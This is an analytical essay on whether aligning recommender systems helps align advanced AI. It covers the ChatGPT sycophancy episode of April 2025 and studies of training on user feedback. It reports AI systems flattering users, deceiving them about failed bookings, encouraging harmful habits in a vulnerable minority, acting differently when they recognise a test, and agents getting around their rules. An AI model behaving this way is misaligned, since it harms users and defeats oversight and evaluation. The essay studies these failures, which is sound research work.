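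The danger Leicht describes depends on what the allies ask for. DAIR's demand that companies document their training data and models could serve both camps, since outsiders need that information to investigate discrimination and can also use it to look for dangerous abilities. But parents could win a ban on chatbots for children while companies went on testing powerful agents as before, and people worried about extinction would have spent their effort on a law that did nothing about their main concern.

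## The 2019 proposal to prepare for advanced AI by fixing recommender systems

In *Aligning Recommender Systems as Cause Area* (2019), written for effective altruists, Vendrov and Nixon argued that getting recommender systems to serve their users better was one of the best causes available, mainly because the work would also help people align advanced AI. If present harms and the danger of extinction came from the same technical problem, as this proposal suggests, people worried about either could work on it together without the concessions a political coalition requires.

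They wanted these systems to give people what they would choose with more information and time to think, which may differ from what they click on. For example, a user could write that she wanted to get fit or see more of her friends, and the system would adjust its suggestions slightly towards that goal. Or it could send her a monthly summary of the time she had spent on politics, sport and entertainment, and ask how she would rather divide it.

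Because billions of people already use recommender systems, researchers can test an idea on real users and try another if it fails. Vendrov and Nixon also expected early successes to attract money and researchers.

### Five problems in common

Search engines and feeds are constantly attacked by website owners trying to push their pages up the results and by intelligence agencies trying to influence elections. No company could assemble a team of mock attackers with comparable resources, so researchers would learn a lot about making AI systems robust from a recommender that stayed aligned in public use. What they learn should apply best to misuse, where outsiders try to trick a model into helping them. It is less relevant to a system that gets around its rules on its own, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026. The acceptable failure rate also differs, because a search engine that ranks some spam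 too high is still useful, while even one catastrophic failure of an advanced AI might be unacceptable.

A person can tell a machine more in a sentence than in a click. Vendrov and Nixon hoped that AI systems could learn human values from language, partly because people learn values from stories and moral claims. A recommender that understood "I want to spend more time with friends" would be a step towards that. But a system can understand a goal without pursuing it, as Alexander pointed out in 2015 with his evil genie.

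Recommender systems and advanced AI also both need more careful human judgement than people can supply. A recommender has millions of clicks but very few considered opinions, so researchers could use it to test ways of learning more from those few. In one method, active learning, the system chooses the examples that would be most useful for a person to judge. The similarity holds only while people can judge well. A user knows whether she enjoyed a film, but she may not know whether a long computer program is safe, and if she judges it wrongly, these methods would spread her mistake.

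Safe systems may also have to explain their choices and ask people what they really want, and conversational search would be a good place to practise both. But a recommender has little incentive to mislead anyone about why it suggested a running video. METR worries that later models might learn to hide misbehaviour, and explanations that work for an honest system may fail with one that hides it.

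The last shared problem is human weakness. The success of some proposals for controlling advanced AI depends on how well people judge a debate between two AI systems. Recommender companies hold the largest records of real human decisions and constantly test ways of combining ratings and reviews. But most of those records show what people do while browsing, which may reveal little about how they weigh a difficult argument.

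### How 10% became 0.1%

Vendrov and Nixon thought it plausible that solving recommender alignment would solve 1 to 10% of the whole alignment problem for advanced AI. They then took an estimate from 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, that doubling the $10 million a year then spent on AI safety would reduce AI risk by about 1%. Multiplying the two gives the benefit they claimed:

- Low estimate: 1% × 1% = 0.01%
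- High estimate: 10% × 1% = 0.1%

The multiplication is hard to justify. If failed alignment is the main source of AI risk, solving 1 to 10% of the problem might reduce the risk by roughly 1 to 10%, a hundred times more than they claimed. Their result makes sense if solving recommender alignment is worth 1 to 10% as much as doubling the effort on AI safety, but that is a different claim, and they gave no separate argument for it.

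They also estimated the direct benefit to users. People spent about 2.4 billion hours a day on Facebook, YouTube and Netflix, or 100 million years every year. If better recommendations improved that time by 1%, users would gain a million quality-adjusted life years, each equivalent to a year in full health. The corresponding figure for AI risk, also from 80,000 Hours, was 3 billion a year, and 0.01 to 0.1% of that is 300,000 to 3 million.

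These estimates make the two benefits about the same size, but the proposal's logarithmic scores, which are based on them, put the AI benefit three points ahead. Seven points on that scale separate 1 million from 3 billion, so a three-point lead means the AI benefit is about thirty times as large.

Vendrov wrote that he had "very low confidence that these numbers mean anything". The two men saw about a 30% chance that their model was wrong in a way that dramatically undermined the analysis, and they could imagine the overlap being 0.1% or 90% instead of 1 to 10%. Their method would then give a reduction in AI risk of anywhere from 0.001% to 0.9%. The 1% figure, from 2017, is also out of date, because doubling the spending on AI safety would now cost far more than $10 million.

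### Ways the work could backfire

Vendrov and Nixon gave three warnings about their own proposal. One was that if recommenders came to seem caring and reliable, people might trust AI in general and hand over more decisions to it, even though the methods that made recommenders safe might stop working on more capable systems. So far this seems the least pressing of the three for feeds, which parents and officials distrust, but a helpful chatbot is more likely to inspire false confidence.

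They also warned of dual use, because a company that can reduce the anger in a feed can also increase it, as Piccardi's team did for some participants in its experiment. A company could also use a system's understanding of users' long-term goals to keep them on the site.

A partially aligned recommender system could also do harm. If it suppressed upsetting posts, it might hide justified anger, such as anger at a genocide or at the failure to plan for Hurricane Katrina. Political positions that tend to upset people would become less visible, whether or not they were right. Users would find the feed pleasant, so this failure would be harder to notice than a feed full of insults.

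### Whether there was a problem to fix

In the comments, Rohin Shah questioned the four sources that Vendrov and Nixon had linked to as evidence of harm. Two were news articles, which Shah ignores on principle, and the third was a study of what users believed about Facebook's algorithm. The fourth found that phones reduce cognitive capacity, but Shah asked why anyone should blame recommender systems when email might be responsible. He was unsure whether there was a problem.

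In October 2021 the authors added a note conceding that the evidence of specific harms was "quite weak and speculative", but they said their main argument did not strongly depend on that evidence. Researchers have since found better evidence on anger and political opinions, but Shah's question about email still applies to much of the research on teenagers.

Shah also argued that without a specific problem to fix, nobody could be confident that a change would do more good than harm. One of the proposal's authors had replied that some changes would be good even if recommenders did no particular damage, such as optimising for people's considered judgements or letting them state their goals in words. Shah imagined how each might go wrong. A company might train a reward model on a few thousand considered judgements, too few to cover unusual posts, and the model might give high scores to posts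 encouraging suicide. People asked to reflect might reject all their "unvirtuous" entertainment and then stop using the service. Users who could search in plain language might ask for and receive proof that their political opponents were terrible.

These cases are invented, but the reward model in the first supports Vendrov and Nixon in one respect, because chatbot developers face the same difficulty when a reward model scores answers unlike any that people have judged.

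Shah's third objection was that anyone whose main concern is advanced AI should do whatever helps most with that, which he expected would not be work on recommenders. The skills overlap, so few people would be suited only to recommender work. This objection is stronger now than it was in 2019, when alignment researchers often tested their ideas in toy environments and recommenders offered real users and messy human goals. Chatbots now offer both, and they are much closer to the systems that worry Shah.

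### Whether recommenders plan

Shah thought the central difficulty of alignment was that an AI system would act deliberately and make plans in situations nobody had foreseen, and that recommenders did not do this. One of the authors answered that companies trained a small but growing share of recommenders by reinforcement learning, and that such systems could carry out new sequences of actions towards an objective and met new situations all the time. Shah asked how the author knew this. He thought most systems trained this way were better understood as repeating what had worked before, with possible exceptions among the largest, such as the game-playing program AlphaZero.

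A feed would have something like a plan if it showed someone a mild political video today because that would make her watch angrier ones for hours next month. A feed that shows her the video because similar people watched it has no plan, even if she ends up watching the angrier ones. X's published ranking code fits Shah's description better, since it contains no sequence of steps for changing the user.

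Experience in choosing better proxies may carry over to advanced AI, because a system can pursue a bad proxy without planning anything. But work on feeds gives much less practice in containing a system that tries to escape its sandbox.

### What an aligned recommender would be

A commenter who worked on Netflix's recommender didn't know what it would mean for the system to be aligned, or how to measure alignment. They were certain that people preferred Netflix's and YouTube's suggestions to random ones, so in that basic sense the systems were already aligned. Another commenter doubted even this. YouTube's recommendations led them to watch more than they wanted, and they had tried to turn the recommendations off.

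One difficulty for the Netflix employee was that people say they want uplifting documentaries and then watch crime shows. Few users rate anything, and fewer adjust settings. If Netflix followed people's stated wishes and more of them cancelled, it would be unclear which preference was the real one. The employee added that Netflix earns money from subscriptions, not viewing time, so its interests should match its customers' as long as people pay for what they want.

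That defence is weaker for a free feed funded by adverts. But the question about measurement is a serious problem for Vendrov and Nixon, because fast feedback from real users is useful only if researchers can tell success from failure. One of the authors thought companies would adopt a well-tested measure of alignment even if it slowed their growth somewhat. A later commenter replied that the problem was political rather than a matter of research, since the algorithms already did what their makers intended. Bier's account of how X dealt with ragebait partly supports the commenter, since X knew the cause before it changed the weight.

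### The stronger claim for short-term alignment

The mathematician Lê Nguyên Hoang went further and argued that aligning today's algorithms should be the top priority whether or not one worries about advanced AI. He thought it would be easier to interest scientists, engineers and politicians in a problem they could already see, and that alignment would eventually need thousands of them. He also hoped that aligned recommenders would promote videos about vaccination, effective charities and long-term risks.

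The recruiting argument is plausible, and it requires only people to transfer, not methods. The hope about videos is harder to accept as alignment, because many users have never asked for such videos. A company that promoted them would be using its feed to spread opinions it approved of.

One commenter on the 2019 proposal suggested that aligning recommenders might be harder than aligning advanced AI, because people must choose the right objective without an advanced AI's help. Creators also adapt to every change in the ranking. The commenter concluded that recommenders were a perfect place to practise. But if recommenders are that hard to align, the quick successes that were supposed to attract researchers are less likely.

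### Which way the ideas have moved

Vendrov and Nixon expected work on recommenders to help with advanced AI. They soon joined a project that did the reverse, looking to research on AI alignment for ways to improve recommenders. It was published as *What are you optimizing for?* (Stray, Vendrov and colleagues, 2021). Vendrov and Nixon's employer kept their names off earlier versions of the paper.

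The proposal first described how companies were already fixing problems, a process it called "values engineering". Staff identify something unwanted, such as clickbait (headlines that attract clicks to disappointing articles), and find a way to detect it. Early systems measured how long people stayed on a page after clicking, and later ones learnt from examples that people had labelled. Staff then adjust the ranking to show less of it. This worked for various problems, but each took months or years, and designers dealt first with those they happened to notice. A fix could also cause a new problem. For example, optimising for time spent instead of clicks might reduce clickbait but increase addiction.

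Stray and colleagues recommended measuring well-being better, involving users in the design, learning people's values through interaction, and asking for their judgement after they had time to reflect. They described a food-delivery charity where drivers, donors, recipients and staff each helped build a model of their own views. The models then voted on how the charity should match deliveries to people, and the participants considered the result fairer. This partly answers the Netflix employee, since people can agree on a procedure for making trade-offs without agreeing on one measure of success.

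Values engineering is also the kind of work least likely to transfer, because a clickbait detector is no use in a system that writes software. A commenter warned of this in 2019. They wanted people to choose methods for recommenders that would also work on more advanced systems, and feared that solving the problem early with a narrower method would mean losing the chance to try them.

Vendrov later co-authored *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025), which argues that recommenders that maximise engagement and chatbots trained on human preferences both treat a choice as evidence of what someone values, though it may reflect an addiction, social pressure or a passing mood. In its view, both also record that a person prefers one thing to another without recording why. The paper proposes richer models that could distinguish a lasting value from a passing preference, but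 acknowledges that this approach is still mostly theoretical. It supports the idea that the two systems share a flaw, but does not yet show that a repair developed for one works on the other.

### Bridging and a six-month test

The best-developed alternative to engagement ranking is bridging, which favours posts that appeal to people who usually disagree. Suppose 70% of users are in one political group and 30% in another. Post A pleases 90% of the larger group and 10% of the smaller one, or 66% of users overall. Post B pleases 60% of the larger group and 55% of the smaller one, or 58.5% overall. Ranking by popularity puts A first. A simple bridging rule could score each post by its approval in the group that likes it less, which would put B first with 55% to A's 10%.

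X and the discussion platform Polis have used bridging "with varying success", according to *Re-Ranking News Comments by Constructiveness and Curiosity Significantly Increases Perceived Respect* (2024). Shah had already imagined that bridging could leave the population ignorant, because political news nearly always divides people and a bridging system might stop recommending it.

In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (January 2024), the Center for Human-Compatible AI invited researchers to submit new ranking algorithms, offered $60,000 in prizes and promised to test the winners on real users. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) report the results in a paper of the same title. From September 2024 to February 2025, a browser extension changed what people saw on Facebook, Reddit and X. The 9,386 participants included a control group with ordinary feeds. The main outcome was a polarisation index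 that combined people's feelings towards the two American parties with how comfortable they were having friends on the other side.

| Algorithm | What it did | Change in polarisation, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moved up posts showing compassion, curiosity or reasoning | Not significant |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Did the same and moved down insults and outrage | −0.042 |
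| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones that defied party stereotypes | Not significant |
| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones likely to interest both parties | Not significant |
| Add News | Inserted stories from 95 credible and politically varied sources | −0.044 |

Together, the five algorithms reduced polarisation by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other narrowed by 1.5 points on a 100-point scale, partly because they felt less warmth towards their own. That would undo about two and a half years of the average increase in American polarisation. The researchers tested ten main outcomes, so one result below the usual 5% threshold could easily be luck. But all five algorithms had estimates in the same direction, and Piccardi's team had found a similar effect on X.

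The evidence for bridging itself is weaker than the overall result suggests. Diverse Approval came closest to the rule in the example above, but its effect was not significant. The effect of promoting constructive posts without demoting toxic ones was not significant either, although the researchers could not statistically distinguish that version from the one that did both. The Prosocial Design Network's *Upranking Civility* rates the evidence for promoting civil posts as "emergent". Shah's fear about ignorance did not come true, since none of the algorithms measurably changed what people knew about the news. Diverse Approval's design avoided that danger by replacing political posts with other political posts.

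Users' time fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit but rose by 0.32 on X, so a healthier feed need not greatly reduce the time people spend on a platform. Stafford's *Another algorithm is possible* quotes Stray as saying, "No, we don't know why we see this particular pattern." People also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, mainly in the groups that saw added news or challenges to stereotypes. The Netflix employee had described this trade-off, and the experiment can't settle whether people's complaints or their reduced hostility should count for more.

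Stray and colleagues expect a larger effect if a platform changed everyone's feed, since creators would have a reason to write more constructive posts. Creators might also learn to imitate compassion to rank higher. The experiment could not test this, because creators had no reason to adapt to rankings that only a few thousand people saw, so it left out the attacks that Vendrov and Nixon considered one of the main reasons to study recommenders.

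Even within social media, the findings may not last. The Prosocial Design Network's *Prosocial Design After Social Media* (2026) cites Meta's figures that posts from friends or accounts people follow make up only 17% of their time on Facebook and 7% on Instagram. Much conversation has moved to group chats and chatbots, where lessons from public feeds could be irrelevant or counterproductive.

### What has reached language models

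The experiment depended on language models to judge whether the posts were compassionate, toxic or likely to appeal to both parties. Vendrov and Nixon had hoped that recommenders would help AI systems understand human language. Language model developers made that progress first, and researchers then used it to improve recommenders.

Stray has since applied a similar idea to chatbots. The Center for Human-Compatible AI's *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (2025) sets out his standard of "maximum equal approval" for answers on controversial topics. As many people as possible on each side should say that an answer fairly includes their view, and the approval percentage should be the same on both sides. For example, 60% approval on both sides is better than 40% on both, but 80% on one side and 50% on the other fails the standard because approval is unequal.

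Like bridging, balanced approval rewards answers that people who disagree with each other approve of. Stray (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, turned this idea into a benchmark with human ratings. The default answers of GPT, Gemini, Claude and Llama leaned liberal, while Grok's did not, and all the models were less neutral on politically charged questions. The benchmark is the closest thing to the transfer that Vendrov and Nixon proposed, but it only measures models. A developer would still have to train a model on such ratings and check that its answers improved.

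Chatbots raise a further difficulty because, unlike feeds, they write the answers themselves. According to Tech and Social Cohesion's *The AI changed my mind. Should it?*, Stray objects to making a chatbot neutral by training it never to change anyone's mind, because it would lie to avoid doing so. If a user is wrong about a fact, an honest answer may persuade her. Equal approval avoids that problem, but it is still a proxy, since a chatbot could score well by leaving out a fact that neither side wants to hear.

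## ChatGPT's flattering update of April 2025 as a test of technical transfer

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and users soon complained that it flattered them too much. When one user jokingly asked whether a café serving soggy cereal was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. OpenAI withdrew the update within days and blamed the flattery partly on training the model to produce answers that users liked. Designers of feeds had made a similar mistake for years, so the episode is a good test of whether lessons from feeds help with more capable systems.

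### How approval entered the training

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company updates a model. Staff fine-tune a base model, which has learnt to predict text, on good answers written by people or by existing models. They then apply reinforcement learning with several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The weight given to each signal affects the result, much as the weights in X's ranking algorithm decide how much a reply counts.

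The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. It also changed how the model used its memory of past conversations and brought in fresher data. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial by itself, but that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the main signal scores a frank answer about the cereal café at 0.8 and a flattering one at 0.5, while users' approval scores them at 0.5 and 0.9. If one change makes approval 25% of the total, the frank answer still scores higher, at 0.725 to 0.6. If a second change adds another 25%, the flattering answer scores higher, at 0.7 to 0.65. Testing either change alone would not have revealed the problem.

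OpenAI has not published the real weights, so outsiders can't check its explanation. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) give a simpler version of that explanation in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. They report that OpenAI's teams found they had given too much weight to the exchanges users liked.

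### Good results from the wrong tests

OpenAI also chose which version to release based partly on users' approval. Engineers had built many candidates and tested the best few on a small share of users. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, users preferred the answers of a version known internally as HH and were more likely to return to it daily. By then, OpenAI had come to treat the rate at which users returned as an important measure of success.

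The update also did well on OpenAI's standard tests of behaviour, but none of the tests the company used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Some of the experts who try each model by hand thought this one felt slightly off. OpenAI says they did not explicitly flag sycophancy, but three employees told the New York Times that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss it. On either account, the company gave favourable user data more weight than a warning from its own experts.

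Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation, to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. But Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said that the last couple of updates made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and the restored version was one of them. OpenAI kept that version because it was better at mathematics, science and programming. If the model was already too flattering without the April changes, the thumbs signal can't have been the only cause of the flattery.

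In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published that week, OpenAI promised to give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. The company later added that it would test for sycophancy before each release and treat behaviour problems as grounds to block a launch, even when users liked the model. In August it released GPT-5, which was less validating. Psychiatrists at Stanford and the nonprofit Common Sense Media found it better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, though it missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation.

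Some users found GPT-5 cold. In October the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with people, and he linked to a memo with a goal of raising daily users by 5% by the end of the year. OpenAI had better tests by then, but it still faced the commercial pressure that had favoured HH.

### How closely it resembled a feed

User ratings seem to have made ChatGPT more flattering, even though a thumbs-up is a deliberate judgement and so looks like a better proxy than a click. In Milli's study, ratings had made Twitter's feed less angry. The results likely differ because people who rate a chatbot's answer are often judging what it says about them.

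The feedback also spreads differently. If someone replies to an insult on X, the retrieval model may find more such posts for her. OpenAI pooled ratings to train one default model, so one group's taste for praise could affect the answers given to all of ChatGPT's users, then about 500 million a week. Memory can make an assistant more like a personal feed, and OpenAI has seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases but has no evidence that it does so generally.

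With both systems, harm can occur after the proxy is measured. A user rates advice about her business within seconds and may lose her savings months later. Unless someone asks her again, the advice still counts as a success in the training data.

Averages can also hide a vulnerable minority. After releasing GPT-5, OpenAI estimated from a sample of conversations that 0.07% of users (560,000 people) showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. These figures don't show how many people the chatbot harmed, since some would have become ill anyway. The evidence on teenagers and social media has the same gap, but investigators can read what a chatbot wrote to someone in a crisis,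 which is more direct evidence than a record of time spent on a feed.

OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had also recruited 981 people to use ChatGPT daily for a month. Those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Unhappy people may use it more, but the result is a reason to doubt that frequent use means a product is helping.

### What people knew before April 2025

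In 2021, Stray and colleagues advised feed designers to ask people for their considered judgements. OpenAI's promise to consider long-term satisfaction resembles that advice, but the company made the promise after the update had failed. Neither of its accounts of the update mentions recommender systems.

Research on language models offered more specific warnings. Anthropic had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022, and a later study by Sharma and colleagues found that people and reward models often prefer a well-written sycophantic answer. OpenAI's rules for its models discouraged sycophancy. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, had tested its technology in 2020 with questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts. She told the New York Times that some of the harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen".

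OpenAI had meanwhile begun to measure success the way consumer internet companies do. In early 2023 it hired an audience measurement company to track how often people used ChatGPT, which some staff found controversial, and it recruited many people from large technology companies. It was using the same measures as social media feeds before it had a release test for one of their known side effects. OpenAI had mostly failed to use available knowledge, so the episode gives little support to the information argument.

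### Training a chatbot on its users' ratings

Five months before the update, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) showed in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* how training on user feedback can go wrong. Carroll had also worked on Milli's study of Twitter, so in this case a researcher did bring an idea from work on feeds to work on chatbots.

The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had trained to be safe. Other language models played the users and gave each conversation a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The researchers trained the model on these ratings, round after round, until approval stopped rising. They used four kinds of conversation:

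- In therapy-like chats, users wanted support for a harmful habit. The model learnt to encourage drug use, violence or theft.
- In bookings, the software for buying a ticket failed where the user couldn't see it. The model learnt to claim success or to talk the user out of the trip.
- Some users were undecided about a risky act, such as trying cigarettes. The model learnt to leave out the dangers.
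- In political conversations, the model learnt to agree strongly with extreme views.

These behaviours appeared within a few rounds when every simulated user gave ratings that a model could exploit. The researchers then made only 2% of the users in the therapy chats exploitable. The model learnt to recognise them from background details and encouraged their harmful habits, while giving everyone else proper advice.

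A calculation with invented numbers shows why so small a group is enough. Suppose 2% of users are vulnerable. Frank advice gets a thumbs-up from 80% of ordinary users and 10% of vulnerable ones, while encouragement gets one from 10% of ordinary users and 80% of vulnerable ones. A model that is frank with everybody gets approval in 0.98 × 80% + 0.02 × 10% = 78.6% of conversations. A model that encourages vulnerable users and is frank with everyone else gets approval in 80%, so a developer who watched the average would see a small improvement.

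Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language often showed no change, even in models trained on exploitable users alone. When only 2% of users were exploitable, the differences disappeared. Mixing ordinary safety examples into the training improved the test scores but did little to reduce the harm, even when they made up 75% of the data. The researchers also had another model remove harmful conversations before training. That often helped, but in the booking task the model stopped lying about tickets and instead discouraged people from travelling, which is harder to detect.

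The experiment used simulated users, and Williams and colleagues concede that the setup for risky acts was unrealistic. It therefore shows what training on ratings can produce, but not how often this happens in commercial products. The result also appeared in Google's Gemma-2 models, the largest of which has 27 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model.

Each conversation lasted one or two exchanges. When the researchers tried to optimise over up to ten, training became unstable and harm did not increase significantly. Manipulation emerged here without long-term planning. For this problem, that weakens Shah's argument that recommenders teach little about alignment because they don't plan.

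Paid raters are somewhat harder to exploit, because a model usually has no information about the individual who will judge its answer. It can learn what pleases raters in general, but not what would please one lonely person. Training a chatbot on its own users' ratings makes it more like a personalised feed, which can learn what pleases each user.

### When the model writes the post

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) gave language models tasks in which people compete for attention. Two small models, Qwen and Llama, wrote sales pitches from product descriptions, campaign statements from politicians' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. For each item, a model wrote two versions, and 20 simulated readers chose between them. El and Zou then trained the model on the version most readers preferred. In the variant below, they also trained it to predict the readers' comments.

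The table gives the percentage of messages in which another model, GPT-4o, detected a problem:

| Task and problem | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales: misrepresentation | 0.9 | 1.3 | 2.3 | 2.6 |
| Elections: populist rhetoric | 26.7 | 29.9 | 23.0 | 25.0 |
| Elections: disinformation | 5.7 | 7.2 | 5.1 | 6.4 |
| Social media: encouraging unsafe acts | 1.6 | 1.9 | 1.0 | 1.4 |
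| Social media: disinformation | 1.7 | 4.8 | 7.8 | 5.5 |

The paper's most striking figure, a 188.6% rise in disinformation on social media, is Qwen's increase from 1.66% to 4.79%. Llama's rate fell by 29%, although its posts became more popular. Competing for readers therefore doesn't always make a model less truthful, but nine of the ten rates rose despite instructions to stay truthful. The readers were simulated, but real people also chose the trained Llama's sales pitches over the original model's in 520 of 925 comparisons.

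A news article reported that a bombing had killed at least 78 people, and a trained model wrote that it had killed 80. A ranking system can promote an inflated death toll only if somebody has already written one, whereas a model that writes for an audience can write whatever the audience rewards, including claims nobody has made before.

### What flattery does to people's judgement

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested how AI flattery affects the way people handle quarrels. They first compared 11 leading models with human advisers and found that the models endorsed what users had done 49% more often. When given posts from a Reddit forum whose members had judged the writer to be in the wrong, the models still took the writer's side in 51% of cases.

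The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two of them, 1,605 people imagined themselves in a dispute and read either a flattering reply or one that found them at fault. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight turns. On a seven-point scale, those who talked to the flattering version felt 1.03 points more in the right and were 0.49 points less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also trusted the chatbot more and were keener to use it again.

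This shift is far bigger than the two points out of 100 that Piccardi's team found for hostile posts, though someone's view of one quarrel is surely easier to change than their feelings about a political party. The researchers measured intentions immediately afterwards, so we don't know how many friendships suffered. In the live experiment, nobody knew who had been at fault, so some participants may have been right to feel vindicated.

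Neither making the replies sound less human nor labeling them as AI-written made a significant difference, which counts against both as easy remedies.

### Whether approval is the main cause

Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, found that much of the sycophancy in open models comes from something other than training on approval. Choosing a better proxy, as developers would to fix a feed, may therefore leave much of it in place. They studied three small models whose developers had published a copy from each stage of training, and tested whether each model dropped a correct answer when a user objected, echoed users' opinions, and flattered people who asked for advice.

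Models are fine-tuned on example answers before they are trained on people's preferences. By the end of fine-tuning, their sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of what they were after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. In one model, OLMo 3, agreement with users' opinions rose from 81.8% to 93.5% during a later stage that rewarded answers that software could check. It is not obvious why such rewards would favour agreement.

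These results don't contradict OpenAI's account of April 2025. The developers of the three models used prepared sets of preferences, not live ratings from ChatGPT's users, and a model that already tends to agree can do so even more when a company rewards agreement. The example answers may also contain flattery passed on from older models trained on preferences.

The findings do weaken the analogy with feeds. A ranking formula promotes insults only after a company trains it to predict replies and gives those replies a weight. But a language model learns flattery from the human writing it is first trained on, so a developer who removed every reward for approval would still have to correct its sycophancy.

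### Sycophancy in 2026

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, measured the behaviour in GPT-5.4-mini, one of OpenAI's smaller models, and then had people use it. They compared its default behaviour with versions whose system prompts asked it to be objective, mildly flattering or strongly flattering:

| Version | Agreed with users' views on language research | Accuracy when a user kept pressing a wrong answer |
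|---|---|---|
| Objective | 54.8% | 81.9% |
| Default | 71.7% | 59.6% |
| Strongly flattering | 89.5% | 8.7% |

A model that ignored the user's view would agree about half the time, so the default version was still clearly sycophantic more than a year after OpenAI promised to deal with the problem. The researchers did not run the same tests on GPT-4o, so we can't tell from these figures whether OpenAI has made progress. The figures also come from a small model tested without ChatGPT's usual instructions, and OpenAI's larger models may do better. However, *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) reports that in early tests, larger models repeated a user's preferred answer more often than smaller ones.

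In the user studies, 200 people discussed political questions with one of the versions and 198 others got help with emails. They found the objective version less respectful and less satisfying than the others, although it was by far the most accurate under pressure. But the flattering versions did not score significantly better than the default. The versions also did not differ significantly in the quality of the emails or in how many people changed their opinions. Each study had only about 50 people per version, so the researchers could have missed modest differences. If the result holds, a company would lose approval by making its model frank but gain little by making it more flattering than it already is.

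### Which remedies carry over

Changing the weight of a bad signal helps with both feeds and chatbots, but it takes longer with a chatbot. X could change its reply weight and alter the next feed it served. OpenAI had to bring back an older model because training had already built the new signal's effects into the updated one. Changing the system prompt is faster, and Naveed and Fain show that a prompt can prevent many errors, though with the objective version the model still gave in or was wrong in 18% of cases under pressure.

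Asking users later, perhaps after a month, whether a piece of advice helped should also carry over. This would work well for advice about a business plan that has since failed, but less well for advice about a quarrel, since a user who never apologised may still believe she was right.

Stray's work on balanced approval suggests that bridging suits political answers, because people on both sides can rate the same text. But when someone asks a chatbot about a fight with her sister, the sister never sees the answer, so she can't rate it. Researchers have found a partial substitute in pairs of Reddit posts that describe the same dispute from each person's side. A model that tells both writers they were not at fault is probably siding with whoever asks. Developers could use such pairs in both training and tests, although the pairs would cover only disputes for which someone had written both sides.

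Removing harmful material is less dependable in a chatbot than on a platform that ranks posts. When a platform demotes abusive posts, their writers have a reason to find subtler insults, but the ranking software can't write any. In the booking experiment, the model being corrected also wrote the text, and training led it to a form of manipulation that the filter missed.

Chatbots have no counterpart to social media's chronological feed, which gives researchers a baseline and lets users avoid algorithmic ranking. The closest equivalent is the base model before fine-tuning, but the base models that Yang and colleagues tested gave in to users' wrong objections even more often than the finished models did.

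Outsiders can test a chatbot for ordinary sycophancy more easily than they can audit a feed, since they can send the same questions to many models, as Cheng's team did. But outsiders will have trouble finding behaviour that a model shows only to a few vulnerable users. Williams and colleagues argue that a tester needs conversations like those used in training, which usually only the developer has.

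Experience with feeds also offers little help once an assistant acts on someone's behalf. A user can see which posts a feed shows her, but she can't see whether a booking failed unless the assistant tells her or the software keeps a record she can read. Developers would do better to borrow from accounting and computer security, where people check claims against independent logs.

X's ranking formula also cannot detect that a researcher is studying it. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol reasoned about its evaluation environment, so an assistant might recognise a test, answer frankly, and flatter people afterwards. Williams's team trained models that passed their tests without any such awareness, because the questions did not resemble the conversations in which the models had learnt to manipulate people.

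## From rules for feeds to rules for chatbots and frontier models

Laws may carry over from feeds to chatbots more easily than technical fixes do, because a duty to look for harm and report it depends less on how the software works. The European Union is a good place to test this. It adopted a law for online platforms in 2022 and one for AI in 2024, and the European Commission, its executive body, enforces both against the biggest companies. In the United States, plaintiffs suing chatbot companies have reused arguments first made about social media.

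### What large platforms must do

The Digital Services Act (DSA) entered into force in November 2022, and in April 2023 the European Commission named the first 17 platforms and two search engines that had to follow its strictest rules (Lacourt, 2023, *DSA*). Each had at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The Commission has now designated 28 services.

The law requires platforms to explain the main criteria their recommender systems use to rank posts, but it doesn't prescribe which posts a feed should show first. The largest platforms must also offer a version of the feed that doesn't rely on profiling, which means making predictions from a person's recorded behaviour. At least once a year, they must assess the "systemic risks" of their services, such as the spread of illegal content, damage to users' mental well-being and threats to elections, and then reduce those risks. Search Engine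 Journal's *ChatGPT Is Now A "Very Large Online Search Engine" In The EU* adds that an outside auditor must examine each service every year and that services with adverts must keep a public archive of them. Researchers vetted by regulators can request a company's data to study the risks.

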